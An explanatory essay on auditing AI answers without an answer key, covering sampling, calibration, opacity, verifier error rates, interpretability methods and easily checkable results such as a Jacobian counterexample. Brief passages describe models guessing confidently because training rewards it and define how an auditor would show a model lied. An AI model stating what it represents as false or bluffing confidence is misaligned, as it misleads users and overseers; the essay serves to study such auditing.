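# Auditing machine reasoning that humans cannot replicate: the limits of explanation and ways to question a model when the answer is unknown

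## What an audit without an answer key has to establish

An audit of a machine's answer is an organised attempt to decide how far people can rely on that answer, or on the model that gave it. Most tests of AI models compare the model's answers with known correct ones, which is impossible when nobody has the correct answers. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood open since 1859. He found the proof with the help of the company's model, Claude. It consists of roughly 17 million lines of computer code, which is more than any human can digest, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The hypothesis is either true or false, so there is a ground truth (the correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it), but the auditor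 cannot look it up. The same problem arises with a forecast of next year's election and with many medical diagnoses.

### How a generative model produces an answer

A generative language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text it receives into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These numbers pass through many layers in sequence, and each layer multiplies and adds them using the model's weights, which are billions of numbers fixed during training. The program computes the intermediate results, called activations, anew for each input. The last layer gives a score to every token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, then adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

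Developers call the random draw sampling, and it means an auditor can get different answers from the same weights. If a model assigns a probability of 0.85 to Canberra and 0.15 to Sydney after the words "The capital of Australia is", about one run in seven will answer Sydney. The model then generates everything that follows as a continuation of that answer, including any reason it gives.

The weights come from two kinds of training. In the first, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and gradually adjust the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. This favours true statements only to the extent that the text contains them. In the second, the model produces whole answers, human raters or a program score them, and the developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, known as the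 chain of thought, before the final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits this technique with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

### Three questions

An auditor may ask whether the answer is right, whether the stated reasons produced it, or whether the model knows the limits of its knowledge and reports them. An explanation is faithful, rather than merely plausible, if the reasons it gives produced the answer. "Knows" need only mean here that something in the computation differs between the answers the model tends to get right and those it tends to get wrong.

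Evidence on one of these matters can be nearly useless for another. Nick Chater and Simon Myers, in an article for Warwick Business School, warn that a language model's justification may bear no reliable relationship to the computation behind the original answer. They add that psychologists have found something similar in people, who often make up reasons for their choices afterwards without meaning to deceive. So a model can give a made-up rationale for a right answer, and it can also report its reasoning faithfully and still be wrong.

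A model can also detect a limit without reporting it. According to the review of earlier work in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning that their stated confidence agrees with the share of answers that turn out right. Little of this calibration seems to carry over to ordinary prose. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined how often models hedge unprompted and found no hedge in 75.3% of the wrong answers. Hedging separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.56, which is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer carries a stronger hedge than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing would score 0.50. The two findings concern different models and different kinds of question, so they do not prove that a usable signal goes unreported,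 but they do indicate that the tone of an answer is a poor guide to whether it is right.

### Error, guess and lie

An error is a statement that does not match the ground truth. To show that a statement is an error, the auditor needs evidence about the world or a check on the answer itself, but no theory of the model.

A guess is an answer that the model gives even though its computation does not strongly favour it over the alternatives. A guess can be right, but the Sydney answer above is a wrong one. Repeated runs would expose it, because most would give Canberra. They are much less useful for detecting a misconception that is common in the training text, because the model will give the same wrong answer nearly every time.

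Much of training rewards guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models with students in a hard exam. Under the usual grading, a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, so any guess is worth making. A guess with a one-in-four chance of being right earns a quarter of a point on average. If each wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds one half. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, and describes a further pressure from human raters, who often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

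A lie is harder to define, because lying ordinarily implies intent, and it is unclear what would count as intent in a language model. An audit needs only a weaker definition, that a model lies when it states something its own computation represents as false. Beyond the wrong answer itself, the auditor must show that the model had the correct answer available, perhaps because it gives that answer in other circumstances or because a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's activations) can detect it. The auditor must also show that something in the situation, such as an instruction or a reward, caused the model to answer differently.

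### Opacity, and checking without replicating

The natural way to test someone's reasoning is to go through it oneself. The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, explained why this often fails with computers. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts that he later extended the idea to neural networks, where nobody can tell how the network represents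 the thing it makes predictions about.

On this definition, a process is opaque to a particular person. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that an algorithm may be opaque to only some of its users. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) treats the impossibility in the definition as practical, a result of limited time, money and computing power. Publishing a model's weights therefore does not make the model transparent, because a reader can inspect any one of several billion numbers but cannot survey them all. An opaque process can still be reliable. *Grounds for trust* (2019) argues that reliability alone can justify trust in opaque simulations, though this is disputed.

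An auditor can sometimes check a result far more easily than replicate the work that led to it. Duede and Davey (2024) give an example from combinatorics in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. A cap set is a collection of points, each a string of n digits from 0, 1 and 2, in which no three distinct points sum to zero when one adds them digit by digit and discards multiples of three. For n = 8, the largest known cap set had 496 points until researchers used a language model to write and rewrite programs that search for larger ones, and found one with 512. Nobody can follow how the model came to write the successful program. But any two points determine the third that would complete a forbidden triple, so a checker need only go through the 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third point is never in the set. This shows that a cap set of 512 points exists, but not whether a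 larger one does.

Duede and Davey use the Four Colour Theorem to mark where checking ends and trust begins. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the theorem to 1,834 cases and had a computer work through them for over a month. No human could repeat the work, but the two men understood the procedure and could in principle have said what the machine was doing at any moment. Duede and Davey contrast this with a hypothetical neural network that has never misclassified a test case and approves all 1,834 cases in a minute. They argue that its verdict gives good inductive grounds for belief, like those for trusting a genius with a fine record and incomprehensible explanations, but that these grounds fall short of mathematical knowledge. The distinction matters in practice even to someone who cares less about the label "knowledge", because a track record supports the next answer only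 if the next question resembles the old ones, while a check of the answer itself does not depend on that resemblance.

### How a verifier goes wrong

A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects a proposed answer, whether it is a person, a program or another model. It can accept a wrong answer, which is a false pass, or reject a right one, which is a false alarm. The false-pass rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers it rejects. A single "accuracy" figure does not distinguish between the two kinds of error. For example, on the figures in *Wrong with Confidence*, the crude rule "believe the model unless it hedges" has a false-alarm rate of 11.1%, which sounds tolerable, but its false-pass rate of 75.3% makes it almost useless. Of the answers it accepts, 40.2% are wrong.

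How far to believe an accepted answer also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If r is the share of right answers before the check, p the false-pass rate and a the false-alarm rate, then the share of right answers among those accepted is

r(1 − a) / [r(1 − a) + (1 − r)p].

If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers (p = 0.10) and rejects 5% of right ones (a = 0.05), about 93% of the answers it accepts are right on questions that the model gets right 60% of the time. On questions that the model gets right only 5% of the time, the same verifier's figure drops to one in three. Audits without an answer key tend to concern hard questions, so the lower figure is the more worrying one. Retries make the problem worse. If a model submits 20 wrong answers and each independently has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 88%.

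### Levels of access

What an auditor can find out depends on what the developer lets the auditor see. An auditor who sees only the model's answers can check them, repeat the question or ask related ones. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) calls this a text-only observation model and notes that some developers also release the probability of each token. It describes the limit on what auditors can see as a design choice rather than a technical necessity, and says the industry is moving towards less disclosure.

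The chain of thought adds the written steps, where an auditor may find a faulty inference or an undisclosed assumption, though the text may not faithfully record the computation. Access to activations lets the auditor train probes, and also change an internal value to see whether the answer changes. Training data can show that the model was trained on the question together with its answer, or that the reward scheme favoured a certain kind of reply. These levels of access are not strictly cumulative, since someone who downloads an open-weight model can read every activation and may still know almost nothing about its training data.

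### A proof, a forecast and a medical opinion

An audit of a long proof mainly has to establish that the answer is right, and the evidence for that can be very strong. Alpöge wrote his proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independent checkers accepted the proof and that two tools confirmed that it proves the intended statement. Confirming the statement matters as much as checking the steps, because the checkers would also accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement. How Claude found the argument does not affect its validity, and Claude's confidence adds no evidence once the checkers have finished. The check does not give people an understanding of the proof, however. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes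 the mathematician Daniel Litt, who considers the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and says that no human understands it yet.

A forecast cannot be checked this way. If a model gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning and she loses, the forecast may still have been a good one. An auditor has to judge many forecasts together. Of 200 events given a 70% chance, about 140 should happen, and a count far outside 127 to 153 would be suspicious if the events are independent. Ten forecasts are too few to show much, since five hits and nine hits are both unremarkable. A model that always repeats the historical average can also be well calibrated without telling anyone anything new. A test on past events is worthless if the training data contained the outcomes, which is hard to rule out when the auditor can see only the model's answers. The stated reasons matter more for a forecast than for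 a proof. If the model cites the polls, the auditor can change the polling figures in the question. If the forecast stays at 70%, the polls probably did not produce it, and a user would be wrong to wait for new polls before doubting it.

All three questions arise with a medical opinion. Suppose a model reads a scan and calls a shadow on the lung harmless, citing its smooth edge. A biopsy or a later scan could show whether that is right, while a second doctor's agreement is only another opinion. But patients with a "harmless" reading seldom get a biopsy, so ordinary records are slow to reveal false passes, which here are missed tumours. An auditor would have to deliberately follow up a sample of those patients. The smooth edge may also have had little effect on the model's reading. If the model instead relied on a marking that one hospital prints on its scans, it could do well there and fail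 elsewhere. The auditor can test for this by removing the marking.

An audit also has to establish whether the model notices when information is missing. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that lacked the context needed to answer them. The models sometimes asked for clarification, but when they attempted an answer, they stated an assumption or noted the gap first in only 27 of 471 cases. Although this was not a clinical test, an auditor could easily run the same test in a clinic by leaving a patient's smoking history out of the record and checking whether the model asks for it.

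## Why the output of a generative model is hard to explain

Even a complete record of the computation behind an answer explains very little. An auditor needs a far shorter explanation that still accounts for the answer and uses concepts people have or can learn.

### Billions of steps that nobody designed

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight it uses on a token. A model with two billion weights, which is small by current standards, therefore performs about four billion operations per token. A person doing one operation per second without stopping would need about 127 years for a single token, and a chain of thought can contain thousands of tokens.

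A long computation can still be explained if people understand its procedure, as Appel and Haken did for their month-long run. But nobody wrote the procedure that a language model follows. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Anyone who wants to explain a trained model has to work backwards from its numbers to their purpose, rather like a programmer given an enormous program with no comments or variable names.

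### More concepts than units

An obvious first step is to pick one unit (one number in a layer's activations) and note which inputs raise it. This sometimes works. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers in the mid-2010s found single units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or negation. But a network can also spread one concept over many units, as Geoffrey Hinton and others described in 1986, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts.

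One possible reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations instead of its own unit. In a small example, two units represent three concepts, A, B and C, as arrows 120 degrees apart, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The reading for a concept, which measures how strongly it is present, is found by multiplying the two activations by the two numbers of its arrow and adding the results. If only A is present, the units hold (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. Treating negative readings as zero then gives the right result. If A and B are present together, each reads only 0.5, and if all three are present, they cancel and the units hold (0, 0). The scheme therefore works as long as the concepts seldom occur together, which is true of most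 pairs of topics in ordinary text. A layer with thousands of units has room for a great many directions that are nearly at right angles and so interfere much less.

The first unit in this example responds to all three concepts, so a description of that unit alone would mix them together. The explainer has to find the arrow for each concept, and no list of these arrows exists. Researchers often look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of arrows. Since 2024 they have been able to do this for models with billions of weights. Barez and colleagues list several known faults, including that the dictionary changes when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. So the concepts in the explanation depend partly on the tool as well as on the model.

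### One score for each part of the input

Making an explanation longer can usually make it more accurate, until it is as unreadable as the computation it explains. Feature attribution favors brevity over accuracy. It gives each feature of the input, such as an applicant's income or a pixel in a scan, a single score for its contribution to the output. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the input with a baseline, which may be the training data or an all-black image. Both are *complete*, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for the baseline. Both are also *linear*, meaning that if the model only adds up a separate effect for each feature, every feature gets the score it would have had on its own.

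Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that these properties do not make the scores informative about what happens when the input changes. Suppose two loan models use income as their only feature, the applicant earns 50,000 and the baseline is an income of zero. In the first model, the probability of approval rises steadily by one percentage point per thousand, reaching 0.5 at 50,000 and continuing to rise after that. In the second, it climbs from zero to 0.7 at 40,000 and then falls by two points per thousand, so it is also 0.5 at 50,000. Completeness forces a score of 0.5 for income in both models, yet a pay rise would help the applicant under the first model and hurt them under the second. The general proof works in a similar way. Whatever a model does near the input, changing its behaviour further away can give the score any value.

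The theorem concerns a user who must decide between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near the input, for example "the output rises with this feature" and "it falls", from the scores alone. Let s₀ be the probability of a correct verdict that the user can guarantee when the first description is true, and s₁ the same when the second is true. Then

s₀ + s₁ ≤ 1,

and a coin flip already achieves ½ + ½. The proof assumes that the feature can vary around its present value, that the baseline has some weight outside that neighbourhood, and that the class of possible models includes simple functions made of straight pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the last condition. Linear models do not, and attribution works well for them. The theorem also does not cover methods that lack the two properties. The plain gradient, which is the slope of the output at the input, gives correct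 answers about sufficiently small changes.

Because s₀ and s₁ are worst-case guarantees, explanation methods might do better on real networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the methods' results with what happened when they varied the features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Some simpler methods did much better on tables of data, but were no better than guessing on images. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with a group of correlated features, and suggests scoring groups of features together.

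As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose choosing a precise question and running the model many times with altered inputs. Suppose the output cannot change faster than the input, and the auditor wants to know whether shifting one feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five randomly placed trials would detect such an effect with a probability of about 92% and would never raise a false alarm. However, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. They estimate that testing ten pixels of a watermark would take roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. Still, these results are a good reason to change the polling figures and watch the forecast rather than rely on a score for how much the polls "contributed".

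### A network that adds by rotation

An explanation can sometimes be both short and accurate. In the classic case, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a tiny single-layer network, with roughly 225,000 weights, to add modulo 113. This means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example 55 + 71, where the ordinary sum is 126 and the answer is 13.

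The network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input showed that 55 is smaller than 71. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it got the training pairs right and most of the others wrong, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data it got nearly all the others right too, so it must have acquired some general procedure.

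That procedure treats numbers as positions on a clock face with 113 marks. Adding two numbers means adding two rotations, and whole turns drop out, which leaves the remainder after division by 113. The network uses five such clocks at once, one for each k in 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On clock k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The computation goes as follows.

1. The input weights turn a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles.
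2. The middle of the network combines them into the sine and cosine of the total rotation, by two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. The output weights compare this rotation with the position of every candidate answer c:
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)
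   This equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller otherwise.
4. The network adds up the results from the five clocks, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

On the clock with k = 14, the number 55 sits at 92/113 of a turn and 71 at 90/113. They add up to 182/113, or 69/113 after dropping the whole turn, which is the position of 13. But 21 is at 68/113, so its cosine is 0.998, and this clock barely separates it from 13. The other clocks separate the two more clearly, so if all five count equally, 13 scores 5 and 21 scores about 1.4.

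The evidence for this account is unusually strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the network's errors grew considerably. When they removed everything except the five, it did slightly better. The network learned this use of trigonometry without being taught it, and people don't add whole numbers this way, but they could recognise the method once they had found it.

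But it took a lot of manual work, and according to the paper, larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks. The result also may not carry over to another network that does the same sum, even if the two agree on every answer. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that later researchers found two procedures in networks trained on modular addition, the "Clock" and a less familiar one they called "Pizza".

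### How far circuit tracing reaches in large models

Circuit tracing is an attempt to automate this kind of work for language models. Researchers first build a replacement model, in which a trained substitute breaks the activity of each layer into features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then run one prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes a version in which a contribution is the feature's strength multiplied by its effective weight on the target. The result is a graph of features and arrows for that one prompt.

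The full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it. *ADAG* (2026) keeps only the neurons whose contribution exceeds a threshold. Suppose a target feature has a value of 10, the sum of contributions of 4, 2 and 1 and three hundred contributions of 0.01. A graph with three arrows then accounts for 70% of the value. Reaching 95% would take 253 arrows, and a reader would learn little from the extra 250. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image generators, measures how incomplete a graph is by the part that pruning removed. Its graphs also contain "error" nodes for whatever the substitute failed to reproduce, so some arrows start from something unexplained.

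The best-known figure for coverage comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They added that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Because the researchers chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, the figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for the much larger models of 2026.

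*CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses such graphs to predict whether generated code is correct, gives some idea of the practical limits. It traces a model with two billion weights, keeps at most 8,192 features per graph and skips prompts longer than 550 characters, about the length of a short paragraph. The chains of thought behind difficult answers are far longer than that. One way around this is to trace only selected words of the reasoning, but then somebody has to decide which words matter.

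### Chess concepts that people did not have

Even a complete graph would be of little use if its features had no counterpart in human thought. Chess is a good test because machines are clearly better at it than people, who have studied the game for centuries. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lack.

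They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, they took the line of play the program chose and some lines it had examined and rejected. They then searched for a direction in the activations along which the chosen line scored higher than the rejected ones, and treated each such direction as a candidate concept. They kept a candidate only if a weaker version of the network could learn it from example positions, and if it could be reconstructed better from activations from AlphaZero's games than from those from human games. The teaching test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty test eliminated 27.1% of the rest.

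The four grandmasters who then took part were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The study reports the scores without names.

| Grandmaster | Score before | Score after | Puzzles in total |
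|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

These percentages fit 12 puzzles per stage for three of the players and 16 for the other. If those counts are right, the players gained five, three, two and one puzzle, and the group went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24. It is encouraging that all four improved, but the researchers compared them only with their own earlier scores. Practice with this style of puzzle, or an easier set at the end, could explain part of the gain. The researchers had a better comparison for the student network, which learned much less from random positions than from examples of a concept.

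In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could immediately chase it away. The purpose was to lure the pawn forward, which would weaken the enemy king's shelter and make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to the square it would later retreat to in AlphaZero's line. This player matched none of the four plans for that concept before the lesson and two out of four after it. Other lessons failed. In one about giving up material for space, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle afterwards.

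Schut and colleagues suggest that human players bring fixed ideas about which principles matter in a position, while AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of the pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. Their study makes it plausible that experts can learn some concepts that only a machine had. It doesn't show how much of what AlphaZero learned experts could learn too, because the filters kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples.

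### Finished work and the thinking behind it

Unlike AlphaZero, language models learn first from what people have written. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that such text records the results of thinking but very little of the process. A published proof omits the failed attempts, the objections from colleagues and the slowly acquired sense of which moves are promising. The paper calls two systems weakly equivalent if their outputs match, and strongly equivalent if their processes also match on seven features, such as trial and revision or the handling of uncertainty.

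The main example is Centaur, a language model further trained on more than ten million choices that people made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts choices in unfamiliar tasks better than models that psychologists designed for those tasks. But its predictions often still fit people's choices when researchers remove the instructions or make them misleading. This suggests that Centaur does not rely on what the instructions mean, whereas a person in the same experiment would have to.

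There is also evidence that models and people reason in similar ways. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda et al., 2025) found that models write longer chains of thought on the problems that take people longer. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf et al., 2026) compared the mistakes that people and models make on ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to infer from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. For each puzzle, the researchers took a program that implements the right rule and had a language model propose changes to a few lines. They kept a changed program only if it reproduced a particular wrong answer exactly.

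This worked for about half of the wrong answers examined, from both people and reasoning models. In both groups, the faulty rules tended to be too simple, fit only some of the examples, or link features of the puzzle incorrectly. On the puzzles with programs written by people, the programs for human errors were 19% shorter than the correct ones. The same procedure shortened programs by only 5% when given correct answers, so the method alone does not explain why the faulty rules were simpler.

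Neither result shows that people and models reason in the same way. Very different methods can all take longer on harder problems. LeGris and colleagues acknowledge that their programs do not describe how anyone arrived at a rule. A search that starts from the correct program and changes a few lines is also bound to find near misses. If models sometimes use a procedure as foreign as addition by rotation, the errors it produces would probably be in the half that the method could not reproduce.

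The argument about the products of thought also has a weakness, because models learn from scores on their own attempts too. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, conclude that these models do reason, but that their reasoning is brittle because they lack the grounding and common sense that people have. Richardson and colleagues themselves recognise the cycle of attempt, failure and correction in reinforcement learning. But learning by trial and error does not seem to make a machine easier to understand. AlphaZero learned only this way, and grandmasters needed lessons to follow some of its plans.

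An auditor therefore should not assume that a model used a human method because its answer looks human, or look only for mistakes that a person would make. The auditor cannot realistically expect a developer to explain in full how a large model reached a long answer, but can reasonably ask about one behaviour, such as whether a hospital's marking on a scan affects the model's reading of it. The developer should then state which inputs the researchers examined, how much of the effect their explanation leaves out, and what happened to the output when they altered the part they think is responsible. Without that last test, the explanation is only a hypothesis.

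## Sorting questions by how cheaply an answer can be checked

Splitting 8,633 into two smaller factors by trial division takes 24 divisions, one for each prime up to 89. Someone who has the answer, 89 × 97, can confirm it with a single multiplication. For a suitably chosen 600-digit number, no known method can find the factors on ordinary computers in a practical amount of time, but multiplying them still takes a fraction of a second. When an answer is this much easier to check than to find, an auditor can confirm it without understanding the model.

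How easily an answer can be checked depends on its form as well as on the question. If a model is asked whether 8,633 is prime and replies "no", the auditor learns very little. If it replies "no, because it is 89 × 97", the factors serve as a certificate, which is information supplied with an answer that lets a third party confirm it without redoing the search. So it often helps to ask for the answer in a different form before trying to check it.

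### A sorting procedure

An auditor can sort most questions before seeing any answer, by going through these steps in order.

1. Write down what would make an answer right. If well-informed people would disagree about that, as they might about whether a poem is beautiful, there is no correctness to check.
2. Ask whether the answer can be an object, such as a formula, a timetable or a set of points, whose required properties a program can test. If so, ask for the object and run the test.
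3. Otherwise, ask whether the answer can come with an argument that someone can check step by step, and estimate how many hours that would take.
4. If no such argument is possible, ask whether an event will settle the matter before anyone has to act on the answer.
5. If nothing above applies, redo the work on a random sample.

Many answers contain some parts that are easier to check than others. In a business plan, a program can check the arithmetic and a lawyer can check the reasoning about permits, but the sales forecast can't be checked until the actual sales are known. The blog post *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) sorts tasks in a similar way and lists code, mathematics and web search as easy to check. Some of those checks cover less than they seem to. Clicking on a link shows that the page exists, but the auditor still has to read it to learn whether it supports the claim, and a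 program that passes its tests may fail on an input nobody tried.

Checking an argument is usually much easier than finding it, but it can still take a lot of expert time. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) recounts how nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument. That much work is feasible for one famous problem, but in October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, about half of them unverified. Within days, three were withdrawn over a sign error and fourteen were revised. If one specialist needed two weeks per manuscript, checking the whole set would take about 28 years. When an argument is written in Lean, a program can do most of the checking.

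A prediction may be very easy to check once the outcome is known, but that doesn't help someone who has to decide today. It also has to be precise enough to be proved wrong, such as "the first official inflation figure for March will be below 3%" rather than "inflation will come down", which fits almost any outcome. When the model makes a prediction, the auditor should record the wording, the date and the source that will settle it. Acting on a prediction can also make it impossible to check. If a bank refuses every applicant who a model predicts will default, it never finds out which of them would have repaid.

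*LLM's Verification Problem* argues that properly checking a translation amounts to translating the passage again. That is slightly too pessimistic, since a bilingual reader can spot a missing "not" faster than they could write the translation, but finding subtle errors does require going back through the original. The paper's other example is a model that has to extract one number from each of a million PDFs, sometimes from a table stored as an image. To check an entry, someone has to open the file and find the number. A second model is a doubtful substitute for a human checker, because if checking is as hard as doing the task, there is little reason to expect the second model to be more reliable than the first.

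Checking a random sample gives an estimate of the error rate in a batch. If 1% of the entries were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time, so someone who checks 300 entries and finds no errors can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. But a batch of a million entries could still include several thousand wrong ones, and the sample would not show which ones they are.

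### A polynomial map with three colliding points

Two results from the summer of 2026 show how much an auditor can learn from a checkable object. The first concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian matrix of such a map records how fast each output changes with each input, and its determinant is the factor by which the map stretches small volumes. If the determinant is nonzero at a point, the map can be undone near that point. The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the whole map.

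In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable 5. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, writes it out in full. The map sends (x, y, z) to three polynomials of degrees 7, 6 and 4:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To refute the conjecture, a checker needs two different points with the same image, and a constant nonzero determinant. At (0, 0, −1/4), nearly everything vanishes and the map gives (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so

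f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The two points have the same image, so no map can undo this one. (A third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), lands there too.)

Checking the determinant takes more algebra, but the work is routine. The checker works out nine derivatives and expands the determinant, and every term containing x, y or z cancels, leaving −2. A sceptic without algebra software could also compute the determinant at random points, picking each coordinate from a million possible integers. The determinant is a polynomial of degree at most 14, so if it were not constant, the probability of getting −2 at any such point would be at most 14 in a million.

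The map was much harder to find than to check. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so a map made of three has 360. Its determinant can have up to 1,330 coefficients, and all but one must be zero. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, considers it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map. Verification was complete by the next morning, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, soon confirmed both facts in Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

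This arithmetic doesn't explain why the map works. Gao credits the mathematician Speyer with finding a geometric explanation four days after the announcement. The map is built from the tangent lines of a plane curve, and several of these lines usually pass through the same point, just as two tangent lines of a parabola pass through any point outside it. The counterexample leaves open the case of maps with only two variables, which Liu notes is the one experts mostly care about.

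### A table of 446,224 signs

A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which, for any two rows, the products of matching entries add up to zero. One of order 4 is [[1,1,1,1],[1,−1,1,−1],[1,1,−1,−1],[1,−1,−1,1]], where the second and third rows give 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Raymond Paley conjectured that such a matrix exists at every order divisible by 4. For about twenty years, the smallest order without a known example was 668 (Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues, 2026, *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*). In August 2026, Alpöge and two others, with help from Claude, announced matrices for 668 and the eleven other open orders below 2,000.

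A 668 × 668 table has 446,224 entries, and the number of ways to fill it with signs has more than 134,000 digits. To check a proposed table, a program adds up 668 products for each of the 222,778 pairs of rows. That is about 149 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The blog post *New Hadamard matrices* (2026) describes doing the check on a phone with about 20 lines of Python, and suggests having an AI coding tool write them. A person can read a program that short, so the check need not rely entirely on trusting the AI tool.

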